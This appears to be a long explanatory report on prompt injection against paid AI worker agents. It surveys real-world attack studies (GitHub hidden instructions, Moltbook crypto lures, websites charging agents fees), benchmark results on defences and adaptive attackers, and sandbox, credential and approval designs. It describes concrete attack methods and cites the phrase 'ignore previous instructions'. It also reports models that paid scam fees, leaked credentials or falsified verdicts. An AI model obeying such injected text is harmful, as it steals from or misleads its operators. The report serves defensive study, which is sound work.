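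In a much larger search, Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They looked for text that agents receive but GitHub hides from human readers, screened it with language models, and reviewed the remaining items by hand. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items.

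This figure is not an estimate of *h*, the share of hostile jobs, because most GitHub issues offer no payment and the search left out visible text, research honeypots and agent instruction files. The search would have missed OpenAgents, where the demand was in visible text and the hidden comments were in a contribution guide.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks on five models, using simulated tools that recorded each model's tool calls. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out eight of the attacks at least in part.

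| Attacker's goal | Attacks found | Carried out by GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | 4 |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | 0 |
| Falsify the agent's verdict on an issue | 8 | 4 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models carried out none of the attacks. In 22 of the 43 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 resisted by returning no answer, which would also leave a worker's job unfinished. Each model gave only one response, so the test could miss an attack that needed several steps.

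Two of the cases resemble hostile job posts. In June 2026, one account filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories. Any agent that took on the work first had to follow the account, copy the repository and "star" all the account's projects, which makes them look popular. In the other case, the owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player's request for a new command contained hidden instructions to make the command also award that player a million points and to conceal this from reviewers. The player was using a task description to try to make a worker agent harm its own operator, although only game points were at stake.

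The attackers were often well prepared. Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields. The attacking accounts had a median age of 2.8 years, so a marketplace that blocked only new accounts would have stopped few of them. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the attacks were still online and unchanged, some in issues that the maintainers had closed. An agent that reads old issues for background could come across them.

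### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw. Nobody hires them there, but they read strangers' text without supervision and may have access to a shell or a wallet. Moltbook's setup instructions suggest that agents check the site every 30 minutes.

*Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, by the security research team Zenity Labs, describes an account that tried to get agents to send it cryptocurrency. The account posted that its human abused it and that it would share his private key in revenge. The story was meant to draw agents to the account's other threads, which contained instructions to create a skill for transferring crypto with the confirmation step switched off. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. Zenity Labs did not verify whether any agent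 sent money, so this case shows only an attempt.

The team then ran its own campaign, described in Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. It first tested draft posts on its own agents, which ran on models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The agents mostly ignored plain prompt injections and skipped posts that looked like spam. They responded better to stories, such as a supposed audit of an "agent mesh", and to posts about agents' own settings.

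The live posts linked to a harmless website that recorded its visitors. In less than a week, the site received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity Labs used several of its own accounts to upvote its posts, and cast 14 of the 35 votes on one of them.

The visits show that a stranger can get many live agents to make a small, harmless request. But opening a link is normal for an agent reading a forum, and the result doesn't show that the same agents would have run a command or paid anyone. Zenity Labs never controlled the agents, so calling them a botnet, which means a network of hijacked computers, goes too far. An internet address isn't necessarily one agent, and the team refers to hundreds of active agents in its conclusion.

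In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments made by 27,269 Moltbook agents over nine days. The researchers' software searched for patterns associated with attacks and flagged 15,915 instances. Of these, 61.5% were "API injection", 31.9% were social engineering (manipulation through persuasion or false pretences) and 3.7% were prompt injection. The most popular social engineering examples urged agents to free themselves from human control.

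These percentages describe how often each type appeared, whether or not it worked. The boundaries between the types are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' example of a prompt injection is a post with code for exploiting a flaw in Moltbook's voting system, which would usually count as a software attack. In a separate scan of the same data, they found 5,105 matches for manipulation attempts, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", almost nine times the number they classed as prompt injection.

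About 4.9% of replies to attack posts were compliant, 7.5% were defensive, and 17.0% discussed the post as a philosophical question. A compliant reply is weak evidence that the agent followed the post's instructions, since an agent can agree in writing without acting. Attack posts had an average score six times that of normal posts, but four posts with a combined score of about 2.8 million account for much of the difference. Some of those votes may not have been genuine because of the voting flaw.

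*When Agents Talk*, a June 2026 study by the security company 10a Labs, covers the platform's first 17 days, so its data overlap with those of Zhang and colleagues. A language model classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful. Most of these were manipulative or abusive, and 10a Labs warns that the manipulative category may include too much. The malicious category, which is more relevant to workers, contains 3,378 posts (1.48% of the total). A security specialist reviewed these by hand.

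Some of the malicious posts offered agents a skill that would permanently install a stranger's instructions. Others contained a one-line command for joining a service or a direct request for API keys. One advertised free access to a Claude model through an outside server, whose owner could have read every prompt and altered the answers. A job post could easily include such an offer as a way for the worker to save money.

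A few accounts can produce a large share of the attacks. On 31 January, two accounts that one person probably controlled published 1,884 posts containing a prompt injection, over 1,000 of them in a single minute. Zhang and colleagues' 3.7% amounts to only about 590 prompt injections over nine days that included that date, fewer than the two accounts posted in one day. Their software may have counted those posts as API injection instead, because the injected text imitated calls to Moltbook's API. The two datasets may also contain different posts.

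10a Labs did not try to measure whether any agent obeyed the injected instructions, so its 1.48% figure is a rate of attempts on one lightly moderated site in the site's first weeks. In a job market, flooding the site would usually tie up the requester's money in escrow.

### Websites that charge agents a small fee

In July 2026, Zscaler reported websites that requested money directly from agents. One posed as the documentation for a Python library named requests-secure-v2. Its owner filled it with search keywords so that an agent looking up an installation error might find it. According to Zscaler, hidden text on the page presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix the error. The page offered a card payment link and code for sending 0.0012 ETH to a fixed wallet address. After a payment, it displayed a fake licence key. The page also requested the fee from human visitors. The same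 attacker had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites.

In *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate. A payment of $1 to $5 is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert and fits within most agents' spending limits. In the example job, a worker stuck on a missing library could treat $3 as a reasonable cost of earning 40 USDC. The requester wouldn't have to be involved, since the worker could find the page on its own.

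Zscaler tested the page in a sandbox, using an agent that could browse and make payments without a spending limit. Of 26 models, four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B had mostly resisted Louck's false payment rule, but they may have paid here because the fee looked like a step in solving the coding problem. The test shows that these four models can fail, but Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so their failure rates are unknown.

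A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking crypto holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to rank it as the authoritative source. The models only had to judge which sites were genuine. None accepted the fake when they also had the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the models had other pages but not the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when they saw only the fake. A worker checking a payment page is therefore better off with a trusted address from its operator than with the page alone.

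There is little evidence that any agent outside the sandbox paid. The wallet on the first site had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests these payments may have come from earlier attacks. A human could also have sent them. Some agents may have paid by card, which would not appear on the blockchain. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) lists financial losses among the results of the two campaigns, but that summary is AI-generated and Zscaler's report doesn't support the claim.

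### Has a job post emptied a worker's wallet?

None of these studies or incident reports describes a confirmed theft from a worker's wallet through a job post. The closest recorded loss is the Bankr theft of May 2026. According to CryptoSlate, Grok reportedly translated the attacker's Morse code into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot, and the bot treated the reply as a command to send tokens. The attack involved no job, escrow or acceptance criterion.

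The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such thefts don't happen. A theft of 500 USDC would appear on the blockchain as an ordinary transfer, with nothing linking it to a job description. The operator may blame a bug or a leaked key, and has little reason to publicise a loss of that size.

Attackers may also have had better targets than the job markets. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, 19 targeted projects run by six large technology companies, where a stolen token could be worth far more than a small wallet. The job markets have so far had few genuine jobs and probably few well-funded workers.

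To confirm a theft, an investigator would need the job text, the worker's log of what it read and did, and the matching transaction. The transaction is public, but normally only the operator has the log, and on some markets only the requester and the worker can see the job text.

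## Why do prompt-injection defences lower the risk without removing it?

Operators can protect a worker by marking which text came from the requester, choosing a model trained to rank instructions by source, screening the text with a classifier, or having a second model review each action. All four defences make attacks fail more often, but each relies on a model to recognise an attack, which is difficult when the worker has to follow most of the requester's text to get paid.

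### How the four defences handle job text

Marking is the easiest defence to add. The operator's software puts tags around the job text, or a special character between its words, and the operator explains in the system prompt that marked text came from a stranger. Some software also repeats the operator's instruction after the job text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that Microsoft found marking makes injection harder.

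The tags are text too, so an attacker can imitate them. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, fake formatting and delimiters were among the three most successful strategies against both GPT and Claude models. Software can remove imitation tags from the job text, but even genuine tags don't show the model which of the requester's instructions belong to the job.

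Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, usually with the system prompt first, then the user, then tool results. They show it examples in which, say, the system prompt and a web page contain conflicting instructions, and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked source. After enough examples, the model tends to apply the ranking to new prompts.

A requester doesn't fit neatly into that order. Wuselverse sends the job text as the user's message, which gives a stranger the second-highest rank. If the software instead delivers the text as a tool result, a well-trained model might ignore the request to repair the parser. The training also focuses on conflicts between instructions, and a demand for the machine's settings conflicts with the system prompt only if the operator has forbidden it there.

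Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 290 times as often as direct ones. Neither figure directly applies to a worker agent whose whole task comes from the attacker.

A classifier is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each piece of text before the agent reads it, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. Some filters instead use a language model to remove the suspicious part. Classifiers work best on text that resembles the attacks in their training data. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

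Job posts also resemble attacks because they consist largely of orders to the worker. Suppose that 1% of jobs are hostile, and that a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest jobs. Out of 1,000 jobs like the example, it would flag nine hostile ones and about 50 honest ones. An operator who declined every flagged job would lose about 2,000 USDC of work. If one attack in ten works, accepting the nine hostile jobs would have lost about 450 USDC from the wallet. For a worker with little to steal, the classifier could cost more than the attacks it stops.

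The fourth defence is a second model that checks each tool call before the software executes it. This reviewer could block a 500 USDC transfer in the middle of a parser repair, whatever text prompted it. Checking less obvious actions requires information about the job. If the reviewer's input includes only the operator's instruction to complete coding jobs, it has no basis for judging whether an unfamiliar package is a real dependency. Adding the job text to its input lets the requester try to manipulate both models. The reviewer may not help at all against poisoned tests, because a legitimate job would use the same command to run its tests.

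### A learned boundary

Web developers have dealt with a problem that looks similar, called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into an SQL command, a visitor who types SQL can change what the command does. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder where the input belongs. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value and never as part of the command. This works without anyone having to recognise hostile input, and David C writes that SQL injection is now rare on websites.

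A language model has no such placeholder. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from all the tokens before it:

P(*xₜ₊₁* | *x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₜ*)

The system prompt, the tags and the job text are all part of the model's input. Training can make the model very unlikely to transfer funds when a stranger demands it, but the model still processes the stranger's words in the same calculation as the operator's. The model has learned to separate instructions from data, and no other part of the system enforces that separation.

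David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Tymshare could change its operating system so that the compiler stated whose authority it was using, but he doesn't think anyone can fix a language model in the same way. He writes that there is "a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection was. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk.

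Two weeks later, OpenAI came to a similar view of its own browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a model to search for attacks on the agent. In one demonstration, this automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks that the automated attacker had found.

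Prompt injection is harder to prevent in a job market than SQL injection is in a database. A parameterised query works because input such as a visitor's name can be treated purely as data, but a worker agent has to follow the instructions in a job description. Firm limits therefore have to apply to what the worker can do.

A learned boundary doesn't necessarily fail often. People have no enforced boundary between instructions and information either, and banks still let them approve payments. Experiments are needed to measure how often a trained model fails, and against what kinds of attacker.

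### Attackers who adapt

Defences score much better against attacks written before the test than against attacks designed to beat them. The best-known demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attackers in that study pushed success rates back above 90% against many published defences. They had the models' weights, large amounts of computing power, full knowledge of each defence and, often, human help. This is a worst case, since a requester on a job market normally has no access to the model's weights or the operator's software.

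Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. They withheld which defence was in place and the user's exact request, and reported only how often each injected text worked. They gave a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful texts so far and had it suggest why the others had failed and write a new one. They then tried that text on the agent, added the result to the ranking and repeated the process six times for each attack goal.

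The table shows four of the ten defences tested, all protecting an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The fixed attack is a standard text from an older benchmark.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier screens tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier screens tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model removes suspected injections | 12.6% | 33.4% |
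| DRIFT | Limits actions to a plan, and a language model checks for conflicts with the task | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases when the agent had no defence. PIGuard prevented almost half of those successes, far fewer than an operator would have expected from its 0.0% score alone.

PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed, by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless content that the agents needed. DRIFT lowered that share by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. A worker agent with a similar drop would lose paid jobs even when nobody was attacking it.

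GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the defences may matter less on a newer one. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence. DRIFT was the most resistant of the four defences in the table, and part of it restricts the agent's actions regardless of the text the agent reads. Other designs that restrict tools or track where a value came from also resisted attacks well.

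### Open-ended tasks

Ma and colleagues also sorted users' requests by how much they left to outside content. In a fully specified task, the user names the action and gives every detail, such as a new address to put on file. In other tasks, the user names the action but leaves details to a document, such as the amount and recipient of a bill to be paid. The most open-ended requests leave the action itself to outside content, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

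Attacks succeeded most often on the open-ended tasks. With no defence, the fixed attack worked on GPT-4o mini in 87.5% of those cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. With PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of open-ended cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones. If the user has left the choice of action open, an attacker can write the harmful step as an ordinary item on the list, and a classifier that looks for commands to the model has little to detect. The open-ended percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so this group may contain only a few dozen cases, and its exact rates are uncertain.

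A worker agent on a job market often has nearly open-ended instructions. Its operator may tell it only to "complete coding jobs" and leave the requester to supply the rest. The requester of the date parser repair may describe the job in detail, but that doesn't help if the requester is the attacker, so the operator's own instruction needs to be specific. OpenAI similarly warns users that wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence an agent. An operator could limit the worker to editing code in one repository and running its tests, but the worker would then have to turn down jobs that need anything else.

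### Rare successes and repeated attempts

The largest public test of agents in 2025 collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in one month. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that over 60,000 of these attacks, about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. A benchmark the researchers built from the collected attacks had success rates near 100% on every agent they tested. An attacker who can try many texts, or copy ones that worked for others, therefore has a far better chance than one in 30. Larger and more capable models were barely more resistant.

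Models resisted attacks better in the later competition, which had 41 scenarios. Across 271,588 attempts on 13 models, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they needed to trigger, advantages a requester might lack.

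If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An operator whose worker resists 99% of attacks would therefore be more likely than not to lose the wallet to a requester who posts 100 jobs with an attack in each.

Real attempts are not independent, and published figures for Anthropic's models show how much this matters. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from SuperAlign and cover the model operating a computer through its screen. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate. The tests differ, so the rows do not rank the models.

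| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, partly because the rate for a single attempt is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. If attacks work half the time in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, the average is 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one random scenario succeeds only about 2% of the time, not the 63% the formula gives. Repeating nearly the same text also adds little to the attacker's chance of success.

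A requester can get around both limits. They choose the scenario instead of being assigned one at random, so they can try several kinds of job and concentrate on one where the worker seems weak. They can also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Once a text works, it may keep working. In the later competition, successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when the researchers ran them again on the same model.

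Attacks that succeed against one model can also succeed against others. The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker could therefore develop a text privately on one model and use it against workers that run on another. This testing is cheap (Louck's 1,440 trials cost 72 cents), and no marketplace or operator would see the failures.

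### Why job posts make retrying cheap

An attacker who is both requester and evaluator can recover the payment under ERC-8183, so they need only 40 USDC, plus network fees, to post the example job 100 times in a row. Posting all 100 at once would require 4,000 USDC, which the attacker could also recover.

If 0.2% of attempts succeed, each attempt on a 500 USDC wallet brings in an average of 1 USDC. That is a poor return for an attacker who writes each job by hand, but it may be enough for one who uses a program to post jobs automatically, if each attempt costs less than 1 USDC in fees and model use.

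On a market that lets workers resubmit, the attacker can also reject a submission and try again without new escrow, and the worker's reply may reveal which part it refused and why. In the AutoDojo experiment, the attacker improved its texts in six rounds with much less information.

David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks over repeated attempts, so failed tool calls can alert the operator early. A worker could stop these attempts by logging its refusals and taking no more jobs from that requester, unless the requester came back with a new wallet. The logs help only if the worker reports the attack, which Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't do in Louck's tests.

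### The case that near zero is good enough

The best models have improved so quickly that the pessimistic statements of December 2025 look dated. Zou and colleagues had reached attack success rates near 100% on the agents of that time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports a test of Claude Mythos Preview on the benchmark that grew out of the 2025 competition. The attack success rate was 0.1% for one attempt and still near zero after 100 attempts.

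Coding agents have improved as well. An attacker that adapted its texts over up to 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

Operators can also combine defences. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the success rate of injections drops to "~0" when Opus 5 runs with two further safeguards. One is a set of probes, classifiers that look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity. The other is Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

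Such rates would be good enough for the example wallet. At 0.2%, the operator loses an average of 1 USDC to theft per hostile job. By the earlier break-even formula, a worker with no running costs could cover its losses even if almost 98% of its jobs were hostile. Long before hostile jobs reached that share, the operator would lose more to unpaid repairs than to theft.

Whether a success rate near zero is acceptable depends on how much damage an attacker could do with everything the worker can reach. If the code-hosting token exposed the operator to $100,000 of damage, the same 0.2% success rate would cost an average of $200 per hostile job, and the worker would lose money overall once about one job in six was hostile. The average is also a poor guide for an operator whom a single $100,000 loss would ruin.

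The lowest figures also may not apply to job markets, because success rates vary greatly with the model and also depend on the kind of work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time and against Muse Spark 16.5%, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5, according to Schneier on Security. Within 200 attempts, according to SuperAlign, attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding test, but had a 78.6% chance of at least one success when the model operated a computer. Extra safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1%.

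Zero successes can also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, so their scores have little room to improve. Partly for that reason, OpenAI trained a stronger automated attacker, also called GPT-Red. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark with longer and more realistic office tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. One of those models is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark with a successful attack on it. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but a working attack is still evidence that the model can fail.

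The low attack success rates come mostly from tests in which the attacker's text sits in a web page, an email or a file that the agent reads while doing someone else's task. A model can score well on these tests by ignoring any instructions in that text, but a worker agent can't ignore the job description. In the shopping experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, attacks worked far more often when their goals resembled the agent's task.

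### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give current models a shell, a token and a funded test wallet, and let attackers write the whole job. The harmful goals would include both direct demands for money and more plausible requests, such as for settings or a small purchase. Attackers could try many times, see what the worker delivered and reject it. The researchers would count how many attackers eventually succeeded, as well as how many attempts did. They would also measure how many honest jobs the same worker completed, because a worker that refused every job would score perfectly on security.

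How successes accumulate over repeated attempts would matter as much as the success rate. If skilled attackers competing for a large prize found a few weaknesses early and then nothing more, that would be good evidence that training can make the boundary dependable in practice. If successes kept rising in line with attempts, as they did in the competition with 41 scenarios, a lower rate would only mean that attackers had to try for longer.

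The closest test under way is a three-week public bug bounty from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the earlier competitions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says participants will attack models inside agent software that people use, for large prizes. Reflection, one of the sponsors, describes the bounty as the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. The results would apply directly to job markets if one of the scenarios were a paid job whose description the attacker wrote.

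## How can a worker be built so that a misled model does little damage?

A requester will sometimes mislead the model, but an operator can still limit what the model can do. An exercise inside Anthropic shows why those limits have to be enforced outside the model. In February 2026, a researcher got a colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside server. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

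The user had supplied the instructions, so Claude's safeguards had no basis for flagging them as an attack. A worker that receives job text as its task is in much the same position. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the upload and keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

### Two rules of thumb

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes three features that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can get an agent with all three to fetch the data and send it out. Almost any tool that makes web requests can send the data, so Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely.

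The example worker fails this test, since it reads a stranger's job text, holds credentials and has a shell with internet access. But the trifecta is about stolen data, and a worker that sends 500 USDC to a stranger hasn't necessarily leaked anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's idea, also covers actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

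- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

The worker has to read untrusted text, because the requester writes the job. It also needs some ability to act outside its session, because it has to deliver a patch. The operator therefore has to keep the wallet and the main credentials out of any session that reads job text. Payments require both wallet access and outside action, so they belong in a separate session that never reads the requester's words. Starting a new session is not enough if the first one writes a summary for the second, because the summary can carry the injection across.

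Meta describes the rule as a supplement to older security principles, and it aims to prevent only the most serious consequences. A worker with no secrets can still submit a harmful patch.

### Tools chosen before the job text arrives

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. A worker's operator can apply it by defining a few job types in advance and giving each a fixed set of tools. A "code repair" job might get a file editor, a sandboxed shell and a way to submit one patch, but no email, browser or wallet. Ordinary software attaches the tools before the model reads anything. The requester may influence which job type applies, but can't add a tool to it.

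Leaving a tool out of a worker blocks every attack that needs that tool, however persuasive the text. It doesn't prevent misuse of the remaining tools, and a shell can do the work of many other tools unless the sandbox restricts it.

Restricting a worker's tools can also stop it from finishing legitimate jobs. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called Tool Filter, which keeps only the tools that seem relevant to the user's request. Their 60 tasks involved shopping, GitHub and daily errands, and each required the agent to change its plan in response to something it found along the way. With GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.3% to 8.3%. The filter had removed tools that looked unnecessary at the start but were needed later. A worker that only repairs code would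 probably lose less work, because most repairs need the same few tools.

Progent, another defence, instead checks every tool call against rules that a language model can update during the task. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack that tried to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, but the researchers tried only one handwritten template. With Progent, task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. On a 40 USDC job, the extra calls could use up much of the pay.

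Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An operator who adopts these designs would run a specialized worker that declines most jobs on the board.

### Credentials that work for one job

Following Hardy's idea of capabilities, the operator can replace the worker's broad code-hosting token with a credential that works only for the date parser's repository. If the credential also expires at the job's deadline, a thief can misuse it for only a few hours.

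The operator can also keep the real token away from the worker. In the web version of Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy, a program that passes requests on to GitHub. The proxy checks the credential and the request, for example that the agent is pushing code only to the branch set for that session. It then adds the real token and forwards the request. Because the token is never in the sandbox, code that takes over the sandbox can't copy it.

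The worker can still put a harmful change on the permitted branch. The operator also has to maintain the software that issues credentials and checks requests, and that software can have flaws. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up, but the proxy Anthropic built itself failed.

### A disposable sandbox

The sandbox is the main protection against the requester's test code. It should contain a copy of the repository, the tools needed to build it and nothing else of value. The operator creates a new sandbox for each job and deletes it afterwards, along with anything the tests installed.

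Anthropic says a sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network. Harmful code with open network access can send out any secret it finds. If the code can change files outside the sandbox, it can use them to escape and get past the network limits too.

Software usually restricts network access with an allowlist of permitted addresses. The allowlist for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, included Anthropic's own API because the product couldn't run without it. An outside security researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's API key and tell it to upload the user's documents with that key. The proxy enforcing the allowlist checked only the destination, so it let the documents through to the attacker's account. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only the session's own credential.

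A coding worker has the same problem if its sandbox can reach GitHub to download libraries, because GitHub also accepts uploads from anyone with an account. It is safer for the sandbox to get packages from a service that the operator controls and that accepts no uploads. Even then, a program could hide a little data in the names of the packages it requests, so keeping secrets out of the sandbox matters more than perfecting the allowlist.

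An operator should also start the sandbox first and open the requester's repository only inside it, because a repository may be able to act before the user has agreed to trust it. Until early 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code that allowed this. In one case, Claude Code read a settings file at startup and ran the attacker's hook before asking the user.

The program that runs the model can stay outside the sandbox, which keeps the model's API key away from the tests. But every command the model writes must then run inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if an outside process can choose to run some commands without the sandbox, a persuasive injection or a careless approval may lead it to do so.

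Restricting network access makes some legitimate tests fail, and each new sandbox takes time to start. An attacker may also escape the sandbox, as when the IBM testers took over an issue assistant's container and reached other customers' code. A virtual machine, which runs its own copy of the operating system's core, is harder to escape than a container but slower to start. A separate computer with nothing else on it would leave an attacker even less to find.

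### Separate processes and fresh memory

The operator can divide the worker into three programs. A reader looks at job posts and fills in a form with fields such as the repository address, programming language, price and deadline. A coding agent does the repair in the sandbox. A signer holds the wallet key and accepts only structured requests, such as one to submit a particular file reference for a particular job. The signer is ordinary software with no language model that a requester could mislead. The three programs need separate accounts, preferably on separate machines, because otherwise the coding agent could use its shell to open the signer's files.

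A misled reader can still enter a false repository address, and a misled coding agent can ask the signer for anything the signer's rules allow. Anthropic also warns against treating one agent's output as trustworthy just because it came from inside the system. The form the reader fills in can keep hostile text away from the signer, but not from the coding agent, which needs the full description of which dates fail.

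Memory, project notes and shared folders need similar separation, because an injection saved in any of them can affect later jobs. A worker avoids this if it starts each job with an empty history and can't save anything for the next one. If the requester rejects the first patch, the software can reload only that job's history.

The worker then also forgets useful lessons, such as how to fix a common installation error. The operator could review these lessons and add them to the standing instructions by hand. *SPA* (2026) proposes a less drastic method, in which saved results keep labels showing how far the system may trust them and who may see them. The planning model can use a saved result in a later task without rereading its contents.

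### Human approval

A person can check an action before it becomes irreversible, but people who see many requests stop reading them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the results to promote an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose,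 and they might have been more careful with their own wallets. Still, the lower refusal rate later in sessions is consistent with approval becoming a habit.

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. An operator should therefore ask people to decide on a few whole actions, such as accepting an unusual job or paying a new address. The approval screen should take the amount, recipient and job number from the software's own records rather than from the worker, which may be misled.

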